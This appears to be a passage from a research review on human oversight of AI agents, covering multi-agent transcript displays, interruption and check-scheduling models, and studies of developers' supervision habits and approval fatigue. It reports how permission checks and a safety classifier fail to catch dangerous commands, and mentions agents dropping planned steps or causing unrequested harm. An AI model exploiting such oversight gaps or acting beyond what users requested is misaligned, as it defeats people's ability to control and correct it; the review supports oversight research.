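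Different names in a transcript may not even stand for separate agents. In *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), people discussed something upsetting with either one agent or two. With two, a single request to the model produced both replies, which the software displayed as messages from "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". This avoided overlap between the replies and made the conversation flow more naturally. Participants rated the pair as more helpful than the single agent (5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.83) and felt more connected to it. The method may be harmless in a chat meant to comfort people, but an overseer who saw Agent 2 confirm Agent 1's figure would be counting one piece of text as two opinions.

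Other systems generate each message separately, but their agents still divide the work less than their names suggest. *DocuTeam* (2026), by Lee, Choi and colleagues, describes a system in which users create agents with names, pictures and short descriptions, such as a budget-conscious manager. One model writes all the agents' messages, and a moderator in the background decides who speaks next and when the discussion ends. The manager has a point of view on costs but apparently no better information about them than the other agents.

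Names can also hide a real division of labour. Pinhanez and colleagues made a second version of their chat in which every message appeared to come from a single adviser, although the same four programs still wrote the answers. If one of the programs had given bad advice, the user could not have told which.

### A medical debate rearranged

After their interviews, Kuai and colleagues built MDTRoom, named after the multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings in which specialists discuss a patient. It has three views side by side. The first keeps the patient's data on screen and marks each item with the agents that relied on it and the diagnosis they used it to support. The second divides the debate into rounds, with a card for each specialist that shows its current diagnosis and whether it has changed. The third lists the conflicts between agents, with active and resolved ones shown separately.

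Twelve people with clinical backgrounds, eight of them aged 25 or younger, each worked on one case with MDTRoom and another with a baseline. The baseline used the same model and set of agents, but put the patient's information and the agents' messages into one linear transcript, with no separate views for evidence, rounds or conflicts. In the baseline, participants could respond only by typing text, whereas MDTRoom let them send a correction to particular specialists. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the controls. The agents also debated live in each session, so two people with the same case may have read different arguments.

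| Rating from 1 to 7 | Transcript | MDTRoom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the overall reasoning | 4.75 | 5.33 | 0.250 |
| Could follow how opinions changed | 3.75 | 6.17 | below 0.001 |
| Understood how agents used evidence | 3.92 | 5.83 | 0.003 |
| Could see why agents disagreed | 3.25 | 5.58 | 0.004 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.42 | 5.67 | 0.531 |
| Could correct one agent | 3.67 | 5.83 | 0.004 |
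| Mental demand (lower is better) | 5.42 | 3.83 | 0.015 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.83 | 1.58 | 0.016 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.201 |

The largest gains were on questions that match MDTRoom's features, such as following changes of opinion, which the cards display directly. On whether people understood the reasoning as a whole, the difference was small enough to be chance. Mental demand and frustration, two of the six parts of the NASA-TLX, were lower with MDTRoom, and the other four did not differ significantly. The researchers compared 16 ratings in all, and the differences in workload do not pass a strict correction for that many comparisons, which would require a p-value of about 0.003 or less.

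All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom. In interviews, one called the transcript "a dense mass of text". Nine said that with MDTRoom they looked first at the patient's data and then at the agents' interpretation of it, whereas with the transcript they read the agents' arguments first and then tried to trace them back to the data. Starting from the data seems better for overseers, because they can form their own opinion to compare with the agents' conclusions.

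However, seven participants already had a diagnosis in mind and used the cards to look for agents that agreed or disagreed with it. Reading this way is efficient, but it may help people confirm a mistaken first guess. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when a team's wrong answer matched that of one of the two AI systems, the team missed the other system's correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

MDTRoom's conflict markers have a similar limit. An item gets a marker when agents use it to support different diagnoses, so an error that every agent shares produces no marker. When the agents stop disagreeing, the marker changes to "Resolved", even if the agent that gave way was right.

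Kuai and colleagues report only ratings and interviews, so it remains unknown whether people with MDTRoom caught more of the agents' mistakes. The researchers could probably have scored the diagnoses, since participants had to reach a working diagnosis in each case and a physician with more than 20 years of experience had designed the cases.

### Discussions attached to a document

In DocuTeam, users write in an ordinary document editor, and each discussion among agents appears as a bubble beside the passage it concerns. The bubble shows a one-line summary, and clicking it opens the full thread. Agents can also start discussions when the user changes something.

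Lee and colleagues compared DocuTeam with a version in which users had to start every discussion from a side panel and the discussions weren't attached to particular passages. Twenty people improved a half-written event plan with each version. Both versions showed several named agents talking and offered the same kind of summary, so the study compared two ways of presenting a transcript with several speakers.

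Attaching the discussions to passages helped people follow them. One participant said that without this, "even with just five [chats], it was hard to keep track", while in DocuTeam the passage made the context clear. Participants sent an average of 2.7 messages to steer the agents with DocuTeam, compared with 5.0 in the side-panel version. Two outside evaluators, who didn't know which version had produced each plan, rated the DocuTeam plans as more novel, relevant and specific, but not significantly more workable.

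Other participants found the activity too much. One felt "a little overwhelmed" by information arriving from several places, and another felt the same at first but got used to it. The average workload was slightly higher with DocuTeam (4.65 out of 7, compared with 4.26), but the difference could easily be chance. Since the agents in DocuTeam started discussions unprompted, the study can't show whether people would have felt less overwhelmed with attached discussions alone.

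In an earlier design workshop, all five groups of participants had asked for summaries so that they would not have to read whole conversations. In the experiment, all but two people barely looked at the summaries, because they wanted to follow the discussion and feel involved in it. This is the best evidence for showing each agent's own words, and it is also a reason not to design displays from what people say they want. But these participants were reading for ideas, which can easily lose their detail in a summary, and they were working on the plan the whole time. Someone who returns to ten finished runs has different reasons for reading and much less time.

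People's plans were better, but they were no more confident in them (4.35 out of 7, compared with 4.40 with the side panel). Some said this was because the agents had contradicted them or raised more issues than they could organise. The Magentic-UI checklist, by contrast, made people more confident in the wrong results they accepted. Open disagreement between agents may therefore be worth showing to overseers, because it gives them a reason to doubt the result.

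Visible activity can also reassure people without good reason. One DocuTeam user found that seeing the agents at work gave "peace of mind", but agents can be just as active when they are wrong.

### Builders who disagree about chat

The people whom Naik and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to display exchanges between agents as a conversation. One thought the display should match how the agents work, with a scrollable group chat for agents that exchange messages in one and a diagram with arrows for a fixed business process. Another objected that "not everything is conversational" and suggested voice as an alternative. A third preferred the kind of diagram software engineers use to show how the parts of a program depend on one another.

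The rule that the display should match the way the agents work makes sense for developers, who need to find out whether the agents coordinated properly. It's less convincing for the family with the aquarium question, who need to know that the child's price is an estimate, whether the researcher and the checker exchanged free-form messages or filled in a form for each other. A chat display can also show a conversation that never happened, if the software passes results along a fixed sequence and displays each one as if an agent had spoken.

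Several of the builders distinguished between these audiences. One thought it was too early to show ordinary users the inner workings of multi-agent systems. Another would give developers enough detail to isolate a fault and give users a higher-level account. A third wanted to know what each agent knew whenever it made a decision. Like the Who&When logs, a transcript with several speakers often doesn't show this. In the aquarium example, a developer could see the list of prices in message 7 but not whether the checker ever received the researcher's note that the child's price was missing.

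These are the opinions of 13 people at one company, eight of them in technical roles, and the researchers didn't ask them to use competing displays. The interviews help show what different readers want, but they can't establish which display works best.

### The same words under one name or several

The experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues comes closest to directly testing separate voices against one. Both versions of their chat produced the same text and differed only in whether it appeared under four names or one. Of the 69 people who completed the online study, 33 used the single voice and 36 the four voices. The two groups did not differ significantly in which investment they chose, in whether they followed the system's advice (82 per cent with one voice and 86 per cent with four) or in their answers to ten survey questions, including some about trust.

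The names did change what people asked. With four voices, an average of 47 per cent of their messages were about the three products the programs covered, compared with 36 per cent with one voice. People probably learned which topics the system covered by seeing an expert for each product. In the laboratory, 12 of the 16 participants said they would recommend the single voice to a friend, often because they found it simpler and more direct.

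None of this shows how well an overseer would handle a transcript of an agent's run. The programs predate large language models and chose from answers people had written in advance. The participants were asking for advice and had no finished work to check. The single-voice version also kept every message, including repetitions, so the experiment tested removing names and colours, and readers still had to merge the answers themselves.

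Song and colleagues also held the content constant, but found that several voices were more persuasive than one. The tasks may explain the difference, since each of the financial programs mostly spoke about its own product, while all of Song's agents argued for the same position. If so, the number of voices matters most when they agree, as they do at the end of the aquarium transcript.

Nobody appears to have shown overseers the same agent run both as a transcript with several speakers and as one merged account, then counted the errors they caught. The study that compared a log with a ledger, with the evidence matched, used the record of a single agent. Ratings and preferences are a poor substitute for error counts. In the comparison of six layouts for a model's reasoning, the most popular layout ranked fifth at helping readers find the faulty step.

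A proper test would need to show each run in at least three ways: the transcript with its names, the same messages under one name, and a shorter merged account with the same facts. Any difference in results between the first two would be due to the names, and any difference between the second and third would be due to the merging. Half of the runs should be correct, and the faulty ones should include some in which every agent endorses the same mistake, because that is when having several speakers is most likely to mislead the reader.

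## Interruptions: models, simulations and user tests

A team of agents gives its overseer more to read and may also interrupt more often. Answering is only part of the burden of each interruption. Suppose a parent is writing an email at work when the aquarium agent asks whether the family lives in Washington State. The parent has to notice the message, switch away from the email, and work out what the agent was doing and why it needs to know. Answering takes two seconds, and then the parent has to get back into the email. The total burden is the sum of these five parts: noticing, switching, rebuilding context, answering and resuming.

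The parent loses their place in both the agent's work and their own. A better display mainly helps with the agent's work, while the timing and number of the calls matter more for the parent's own work.

### Losing one's place

Most experiments on interruption are older than today's agents and used much simpler tasks. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. Interruptions disrupt people less between two parts of a task than in the middle of one. People take longer to resume and make more mistakes after a long interruption than after a short one. Typically they lose their place in the sequence and repeat or skip a step, though they often perform the steps they choose as well as before. The usual explanation, called memory for goals, is that an intention fades while a person attends to something else, and the person then has to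 recall it.

In Hirsch and colleagues' own experiment, 48 students made six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order. Sometimes a letter task interrupted them for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth judgement. Resuming was hardest when the interruption came before the third. The researchers had expected that the best moment to interrupt was before the fourth, because people tend to group six steps into two sets of three, and the fourth begins a new set. But the results did not support their more detailed prediction that the third would be especially bad in certain sequences.

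Interruptions cause only short delays in the laboratory. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, people took 1,249 milliseconds over a step after an interruption and 1,020 without one. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) summarises research finding that, in everyday work, people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert. The two findings are compatible, since laboratory participants have nothing else to do, while office workers may open other windows before returning. Time is also an incomplete measure of the effects of interruptions, because a 2008 study by Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that people finished interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort.

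### How often to stop for a check

An agent that stops for review after every step wastes the person's time, but one that stops only at the end may have built several steps on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated this trade-off as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result was wrong, people usually skimmed the whole history, reread it from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the rest.

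Suppose the person last confirmed the work after step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P₀ × V(j) + Σₘ Pₘ × [(m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time one check takes, P₀ is the chance that every step since i is right, and Pₘ is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. The person takes d seconds to inspect each step when looking for the fault, and the agent takes r seconds to redo each step. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. The formula leaves out the time to explain the correction, because every error needs a correction whatever the schedule. The software starts from the last step, where nothing remains to be done, and works backwards, picking at each point the next check that makes T smallest.

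The resulting rule is to check sooner when errors are likely or slow to repair, and later when each check takes a long time. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent got at most 70 per cent of steps right. If the agent got 99 per cent right, the best schedule had a single check at the end.

A smaller example breaks down the time spent. An agent has 12 steps to do and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, so it finishes only 28 per cent of runs without a mistake. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. These times come from Zhou and colleagues' image-editing simulation. The expected values come from their formula, with rounding.

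| | Check after every step | Check every four steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the person, including rechecks | 13.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Checking | 133 s | 43 s | 23 s |
| Finding the faulty steps | 4 s | 9 s | 18 s |
| Waiting while the agent redoes steps | 13 s | 33 s | 87 s |
| Total | 151 s | 86 s | 128 s |

The person has to correct an average of 1.3 errors under every schedule. Each error makes the agent redo an average of 6.5 steps if the person checks only at the end, and 2.5 if they check every four steps.

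The formula leaves out the time a person takes to notice a call, switch to it and then resume what they were doing. If this added 30 seconds to each call, the totals would be 551, 216 and 198 seconds, and a single check at the end would take less time than a check every four steps. The two schedules would take equal time if it added about 21 seconds. The formula also counts the time the agent spends redoing work as time the person loses. A parent who writes emails meanwhile loses only the time spent checking and searching, which comes to 137, 52 and 42 seconds. Checking along the way therefore mainly helps someone who is sitting and waiting.

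In Zhou and colleagues' user test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks at calculated points and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. The intermediate checks saved about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they made tasks 4.5 per cent slower. Thirty-nine people preferred the intermediate checks. Most also said the checks did not disrupt their flow, but they had no other work to interrupt.

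The agent's execution took 78 per cent of the time, which explains much of the saving. People spent more time on checks in total, but made up for it by waiting less and searching less for the fault. The user test compared the calculated schedule only with a check at the end. Zhou and colleagues compared it with randomly placed checks in simulation. Their schedule was at least slightly faster than every alternative there, as expected, since the simulation uses the same assumptions as the formula.

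The assumption that a check always reveals the error is the one most likely to fail, and more checks help only to the extent that people can see what is wrong. People missed an error in five of the 40 trials in the first study, and participants in the controlled Magentic-UI study missed nearly half of the wrong results. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, confirming a step also clears every step before it, so if the parents approve a checkpoint without noticing the guessed ticket price, nobody will look there again.

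### One person and a queue of questions

When several agents work for one person, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026; not the team that built XAgen) models this. In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information that its task requires. It can search existing records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on that information.

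The model assigns a penalty of w to each period in which a task remains unfinished, and w is larger for urgent tasks. It also assigns c to each search, κ to each question for the notification, and η to each answer for the person's time. In each period, the person is available with probability a and, if available, can answer one question. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, in which case the person incurs only κ.

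Once an agent has asked and has no other work left, another search is worthwhile while the person is away if

q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the search succeeds. It falls with every failure, since each one makes it likelier that the records don't contain the answer. A success saves the cost of the answer and the expected wait for the person. In Wang and colleagues' example, with w and η at 1, a search cost of 0.1 and a person available half the time, the agent should give up after five failures.

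An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask a question sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. In one example, adding one unit of independent work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, but this policy still had the lowest total cost. Letting agents withdraw questions could also lead to more answers from the person but a lower total cost. An agent that rarely asks is therefore not necessarily using the person's attention well.

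The order in which the person should answer questions depends on the whole queue. In another example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. Task C is the least urgent, but only the person knows the answer.

| First question the person answers | Expected cost with A and B waiting | Expected cost with A, B and C waiting |
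|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A, the urgent question. When C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. It is better to answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed and free the person for C. No score based on each task alone can put A first in one case and B first in the other, though here the wrong choice is only about 4 per cent worse.

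Calculating the best decision for many agents at once takes too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate how much the total penalty rises when the tasks share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose two agents can only wait for a person who is available half the time, and their tasks incur penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the total penalty. In each period, the policy chooses the combination of searches, questions and answers with the lowest immediate penalty plus estimated future penalty, including these pair penalties. If no search can succeed and no other work remains, it answers the most urgent question first.

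Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the pairwise policy cost on average 0.07 per cent more than the best possible policy. It cost 18 per cent less than always asking and 29 per cent less than having each agent search once and then ask. A simpler policy that weighed each agent's costs but ignored the queue was only 1.2 per cent worse than the best. For a family with three agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from weighing a search against a question. The queue matters more with many agents. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12 per cent less than the simpler one.

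Language-model agents then carried out purchasing tasks under these policies, with a script playing the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11 per cent less than the simpler one. This is close to the 9 per cent the model predicts, though the saving varied widely and there were only ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, there was no saving.

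No real person has worked under this policy. The model also assigns every question the same burden, whatever the person was doing before it, so three questions about three unrelated tasks count the same as three about one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which their model doesn't allow.

### Fewer questions and better questions

Limiting how many questions an agent may ask is another way to protect people's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with eight language models in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. (They are a different team from those that built HANSEL and Who&When.) The agents handled customer-service and shopping requests, while another model played the customer and revealed its preferences only when asked.

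The researchers wanted to measure burden more finely than by counting questions, because a shop's agent that asks a customer to confirm their only order wastes a question that an agent proposing a replacement does not. They define the cost of a question as

1 + (1 − R/20) + (1 − v/10)

where R is a readability score from 0 to 20 and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer should be. A language model gives both scores. A question earns a high v only if the task needs the answer, the conversation and the agent's tools can't supply it, and the user can. Each question thus costs between 1 and 3 units. A clear, necessary question with R = 18 and v = 9 costs 1.2, while an equally clear but needless one with v = 2 costs 1.9.

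Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations without knowing their scores. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Not counting ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher cost score more tiring in 75.0 per cent of their answers and its questions more burdensome in 71.7 per cent. The usefulness score alone matched their judgement of which conversation was more tiring 73.6 per cent of the time, so it accounted for nearly all of this agreement. The number of words in the questions matched it 56.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Needless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. But the annotators read transcripts and were not interrupted themselves, so their judgements leave out most of the burden of an interruption beyond reading and answering.

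| Limit on questions | Cut in attention cost | Task reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the limited agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their total reward. These percentages understate the effect of the limits, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward, so the last column is a fairer measure. Even so, questions beyond the third earned only 1.8 points per unit of cost, about half the overall average of 3.5, so for many users the fourth question wouldn't be worth answering.

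A limit does not improve the questions an agent still asks. The researchers therefore added a review that compared each proposed question with a record of the user's earlier answers and blocked it if the answer was already known. With the same limit, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 per cent. When that demand was equal, agents with and without the review earned about the same reward (a difference of 0.2 points, interval −0.4 to 0.8). When the agents asked the same number of questions, the reviewed questions scored 1.8 points higher for usefulness on a 100-point scale. Review without the record slightly reduced both reward and usefulness.

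The review sometimes blocked questions the agent should have asked. In the shopping tasks, it wrongly treated options listed on a product page as the customer's own preferences. Even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31 per cent of the requirements that the simulated shoppers were withholding. The agents' main failing in those tasks was therefore asking too few questions, which a count of annoying questions can't show.

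### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Many agent runs last a minute or two, and users can't predict the wait or use it well. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. One said a task could take "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes. This sometimes worked, but it mostly felt like wasted time because they couldn't follow the trace. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

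In the usual account of interruption, a person leaves one task, does another and comes back. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent to work is different, because it may finish, stall or ask something at any moment. The person has to watch two tasks at once, which has some of the effects of an interruption even if the agent never contacts them.

Sidecar is a side panel next to the agent's chat. It reads the run as it happens, answers questions about it without being able to change the work, and suggests ideas to explore. It also shows "decision cards", which list choices the agent has made that the request didn't specify, with the evidence for each. For example, in a test task where participants asked for an app to share out the dishes for a potluck meal, a card might report the formula the agent had chosen for the number of dishes. The cards don't pop up, and the agent doesn't stop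 for an answer.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web applications. The median wait was just over a minute in both conditions.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (1–7, median) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
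| Mental demand (1–7, median) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People stayed with the task and felt less scattered, but they found it harder work. Some suggestions were for steps too far ahead, and one participant described a "loop of thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on". Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement. Pu and colleagues measured attention and opinions but did not score the finished videos and applications, so the study does not show whether the extra effort improved them. Staying with the agent is also not always the better use of time, since the participants who left were answering real messages.

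The decision cards are the most relevant to oversight. Six people discovered a choice they didn't want while the agent was still working. One said that without the panel, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. But a card helps only a reader who can judge the choice. A designer with no coding background saw decisions about an algorithm, when she wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

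### What to show on a call, and what not to ask

In Zhou and colleagues' test, each check took 38 per cent less time when people were called back during the run, because they had to judge only the latest steps. A display can support this by opening at the last point the person approved and listing the changes since then.

It is less certain whether a short recap helps people resume faster than a full record. Wolter and colleagues had 48 people talk through an everyday decision with a voice agent and interrupted them partway with a game. Half had an ordinary transcript on their phones, and half had a short stack of topics marked as settled or open. The two groups did not differ reliably in how they resumed, how much effort they reported or what they remembered. Nearly everyone returned to the right topic with either display, and the study could have detected only large differences. A conversation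 lasting a few minutes is also easier to remember than an agent's 40-minute run.

If most of the time a call takes goes to noticing it, switching to it, rebuilding context and resuming earlier work, it makes sense to put several questions into one message. Let s be the time for those four steps and t the time to answer one question. Then n separate calls take n × (s + t), while one message takes s + n × t + b, where b is the time for extra reading. With invented values of 40 seconds for s, 10 for t and 10 for b, three separate questions take 150 seconds and one message with all three takes 80. The gain disappears if the agent holds the first question for a long time to collect the others and has nothing else to do meanwhile.

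Zhang and colleagues give a message a lower readability score if it bundles several questions. But in their formula, poor readability adds at most one unit to the total penalty, while two more messages add at least two. They didn't test how people feel about bundled questions. Bundling also works only for questions the agent can foresee. The aquarium agent could ask about the dates and the family's home state together before opening any pages, but it learns that the child's price is missing only after reading the ticket page.

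For that third question, the agent might log its guess as an assumption and carry on. Asking takes s + t, or 50 seconds with the values above. Logging takes the time to read one line, plus the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the time needed to repair it. If the line takes 5 seconds to read, the guess has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and the repair takes a minute, logging takes 29 seconds on average. This comparison assumes that the parents read the line and recognise a bad guess. If they don't, they may buy the wrong passes. The comparison also fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending report.csv to the auditor.

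Neither October study tested this option. Wang and colleagues name it as an extension of their model, in which agents never act on a guess. Zhang and colleagues' agents carry on without the information when they run out of questions, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether showing users the resulting assumptions would recover some of the lost reward.

Repairs may also be harder than they seem. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, had simulated users add, correct or withdraw a requirement about 60 per cent of the way through a web task. When users added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, and the worst about 23 per cent. The agents would have failed some of those tasks anyway, and newer models probably do better. But an agent that has already acted on a wrong assumption may not fully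 adjust to the correction. The aquarium agent can safely log its guess at a child's price, which it uses only in the last multiplication. It has more reason to ask about the family's home state, because it may use that guess to choose which pages to open.

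## Observation and interviews: how people oversee agents in practice

Participants in experiments on agents can usually guess that there is something to find, but developers at work are not told which of the week's finished runs contain a mistake, or whether any do. Evidence of how people oversee agents at work comes from interviews, a little direct observation and counts that companies collect from their own products. Most of it concerns programmers, who probably check agents more competently than other overseers.

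### Small tasks and quick glances

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers asked participants what they did before, during and after a run.

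Participants did much of the work of oversight before the agent started. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions about the project. Participants also drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. When the plan repeatedly failed to address the problem, one participant wrote the most important lines of code and left the rest to the agent.

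Participants rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues think people skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, the finding may not hold for runs that last an hour.

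How thoroughly people reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. People found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One participant spent quite a while working out the code just to change a font size. When people asked the agent for a correction, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts.

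To keep up, participants relied on four rules of thumb. The right-hand column below adds a way in which each can fail.

| Rule of thumb | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, so is the work | The agent drops or changes planned steps |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| A quick look at the changes will reveal problems | The fault is something missing |
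| On unfamiliar ground, trust the agent | The reader can't recognise a mistake there |

One participant gave the same request to two different agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This is a better check than agreement within one team of agents, but the two agents may still rely on the same faulty source. Another participant had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

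Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations, and the earlier calculation supports them up to a point, since a sensible overseer skips reading that isn't worth the effort. But the interviews can't show whether the developers struck the right balance, because nobody compared their judgements with the code. A developer who accepted a fault without ever noticing would describe the same routine as one whose checks had worked.

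### Attention after the plan

Most interview participants described their habits from memory. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (*I'm Not Reading All of That*, 2026) watched four engineers from a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, a programming agent. The engineers had between less than one and more than ten years of experience. Each asked the agent for a script to find a particular spreadsheet and copy some of its columns into a new one. There was no time limit.

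All four paid close attention at the start. Three checked the files in the folder before sending the request and reread the conversation once the agent had produced a plan. When the agent began to write and run code, two looked away from the laptop until the agent needed them. A third, on seeing the results, made the remark that gave the paper its title. At the end they mostly checked whether the new spreadsheet looked right. One found inconsistencies in it and had the agent correct them.

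The researchers then asked participants about the script without letting them look at it again. Nobody knew how many functions it contained, and only two understood what the first function did. The number of functions is a poor test of oversight, since someone can check a script properly without counting them. Asking what the first function did is fairer, because it is hard to judge code without knowing what it does.

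Four people are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers judged attention from their notes rather than measuring it. The participants also had not requested the script themselves and were not going to use it. The pattern is believable because much larger counts of user behaviour show the same difference between plans and later steps.

### What users click

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. People may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure vigilance in the same way. They do show that people form opinions about plans much more often than about single commands.

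The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in a hundred were harmful. The figure also omits commands that users have told the program to stop asking about. By June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands through, and many of these rules allowed the agent to run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

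Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user checks the agent's actions, and published enough figures to compare the two.

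| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. This is discouraging for the ledger researchers' proposal that software should block what it recognises and pass uncertain cases to people. But the ledger would have shown people why a case was uncertain, whereas these testers saw an ordinary request.

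Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Even the early rate is far below what volunteers in the ledger experiment managed with a bare prompt. This is probably in large part because the testers, like the people working with compromised agents, had other work to do.

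All of these figures come from Anthropic's explanation of why it was making auto mode the default for most plans. It does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the comparison is incomplete. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

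### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions and found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share was above 40 per cent among people who had completed 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

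The two trends fit together if people are replacing one kind of supervision with another. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent may therefore mean that people are watching more closely, or only that they can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action. Anthropic also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the shift in approvals, which is that the product requires approval for every action by default, and some users may always have wanted fewer requests but only later found the setting.

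The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic says the approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. People who disliked the agent's work would have left long before then, so the trend partly reflects the difference between enthusiasts and everyone else.

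Counting clicks in these records can show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but not whether they supervise better. The records don't show whether an interruption was a good one. A developer may stop an agent because it is about to damage something, or because they have remembered another requirement. The records also leave out errors that nobody interrupted.

### A right answer from the wrong method

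The people checking agents in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, had a much better idea of what to look for. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They sat in on meetings and talked to researchers. The report distinguishes between auditing a finished run, monitoring a run in progress and steering the agent beforehand.

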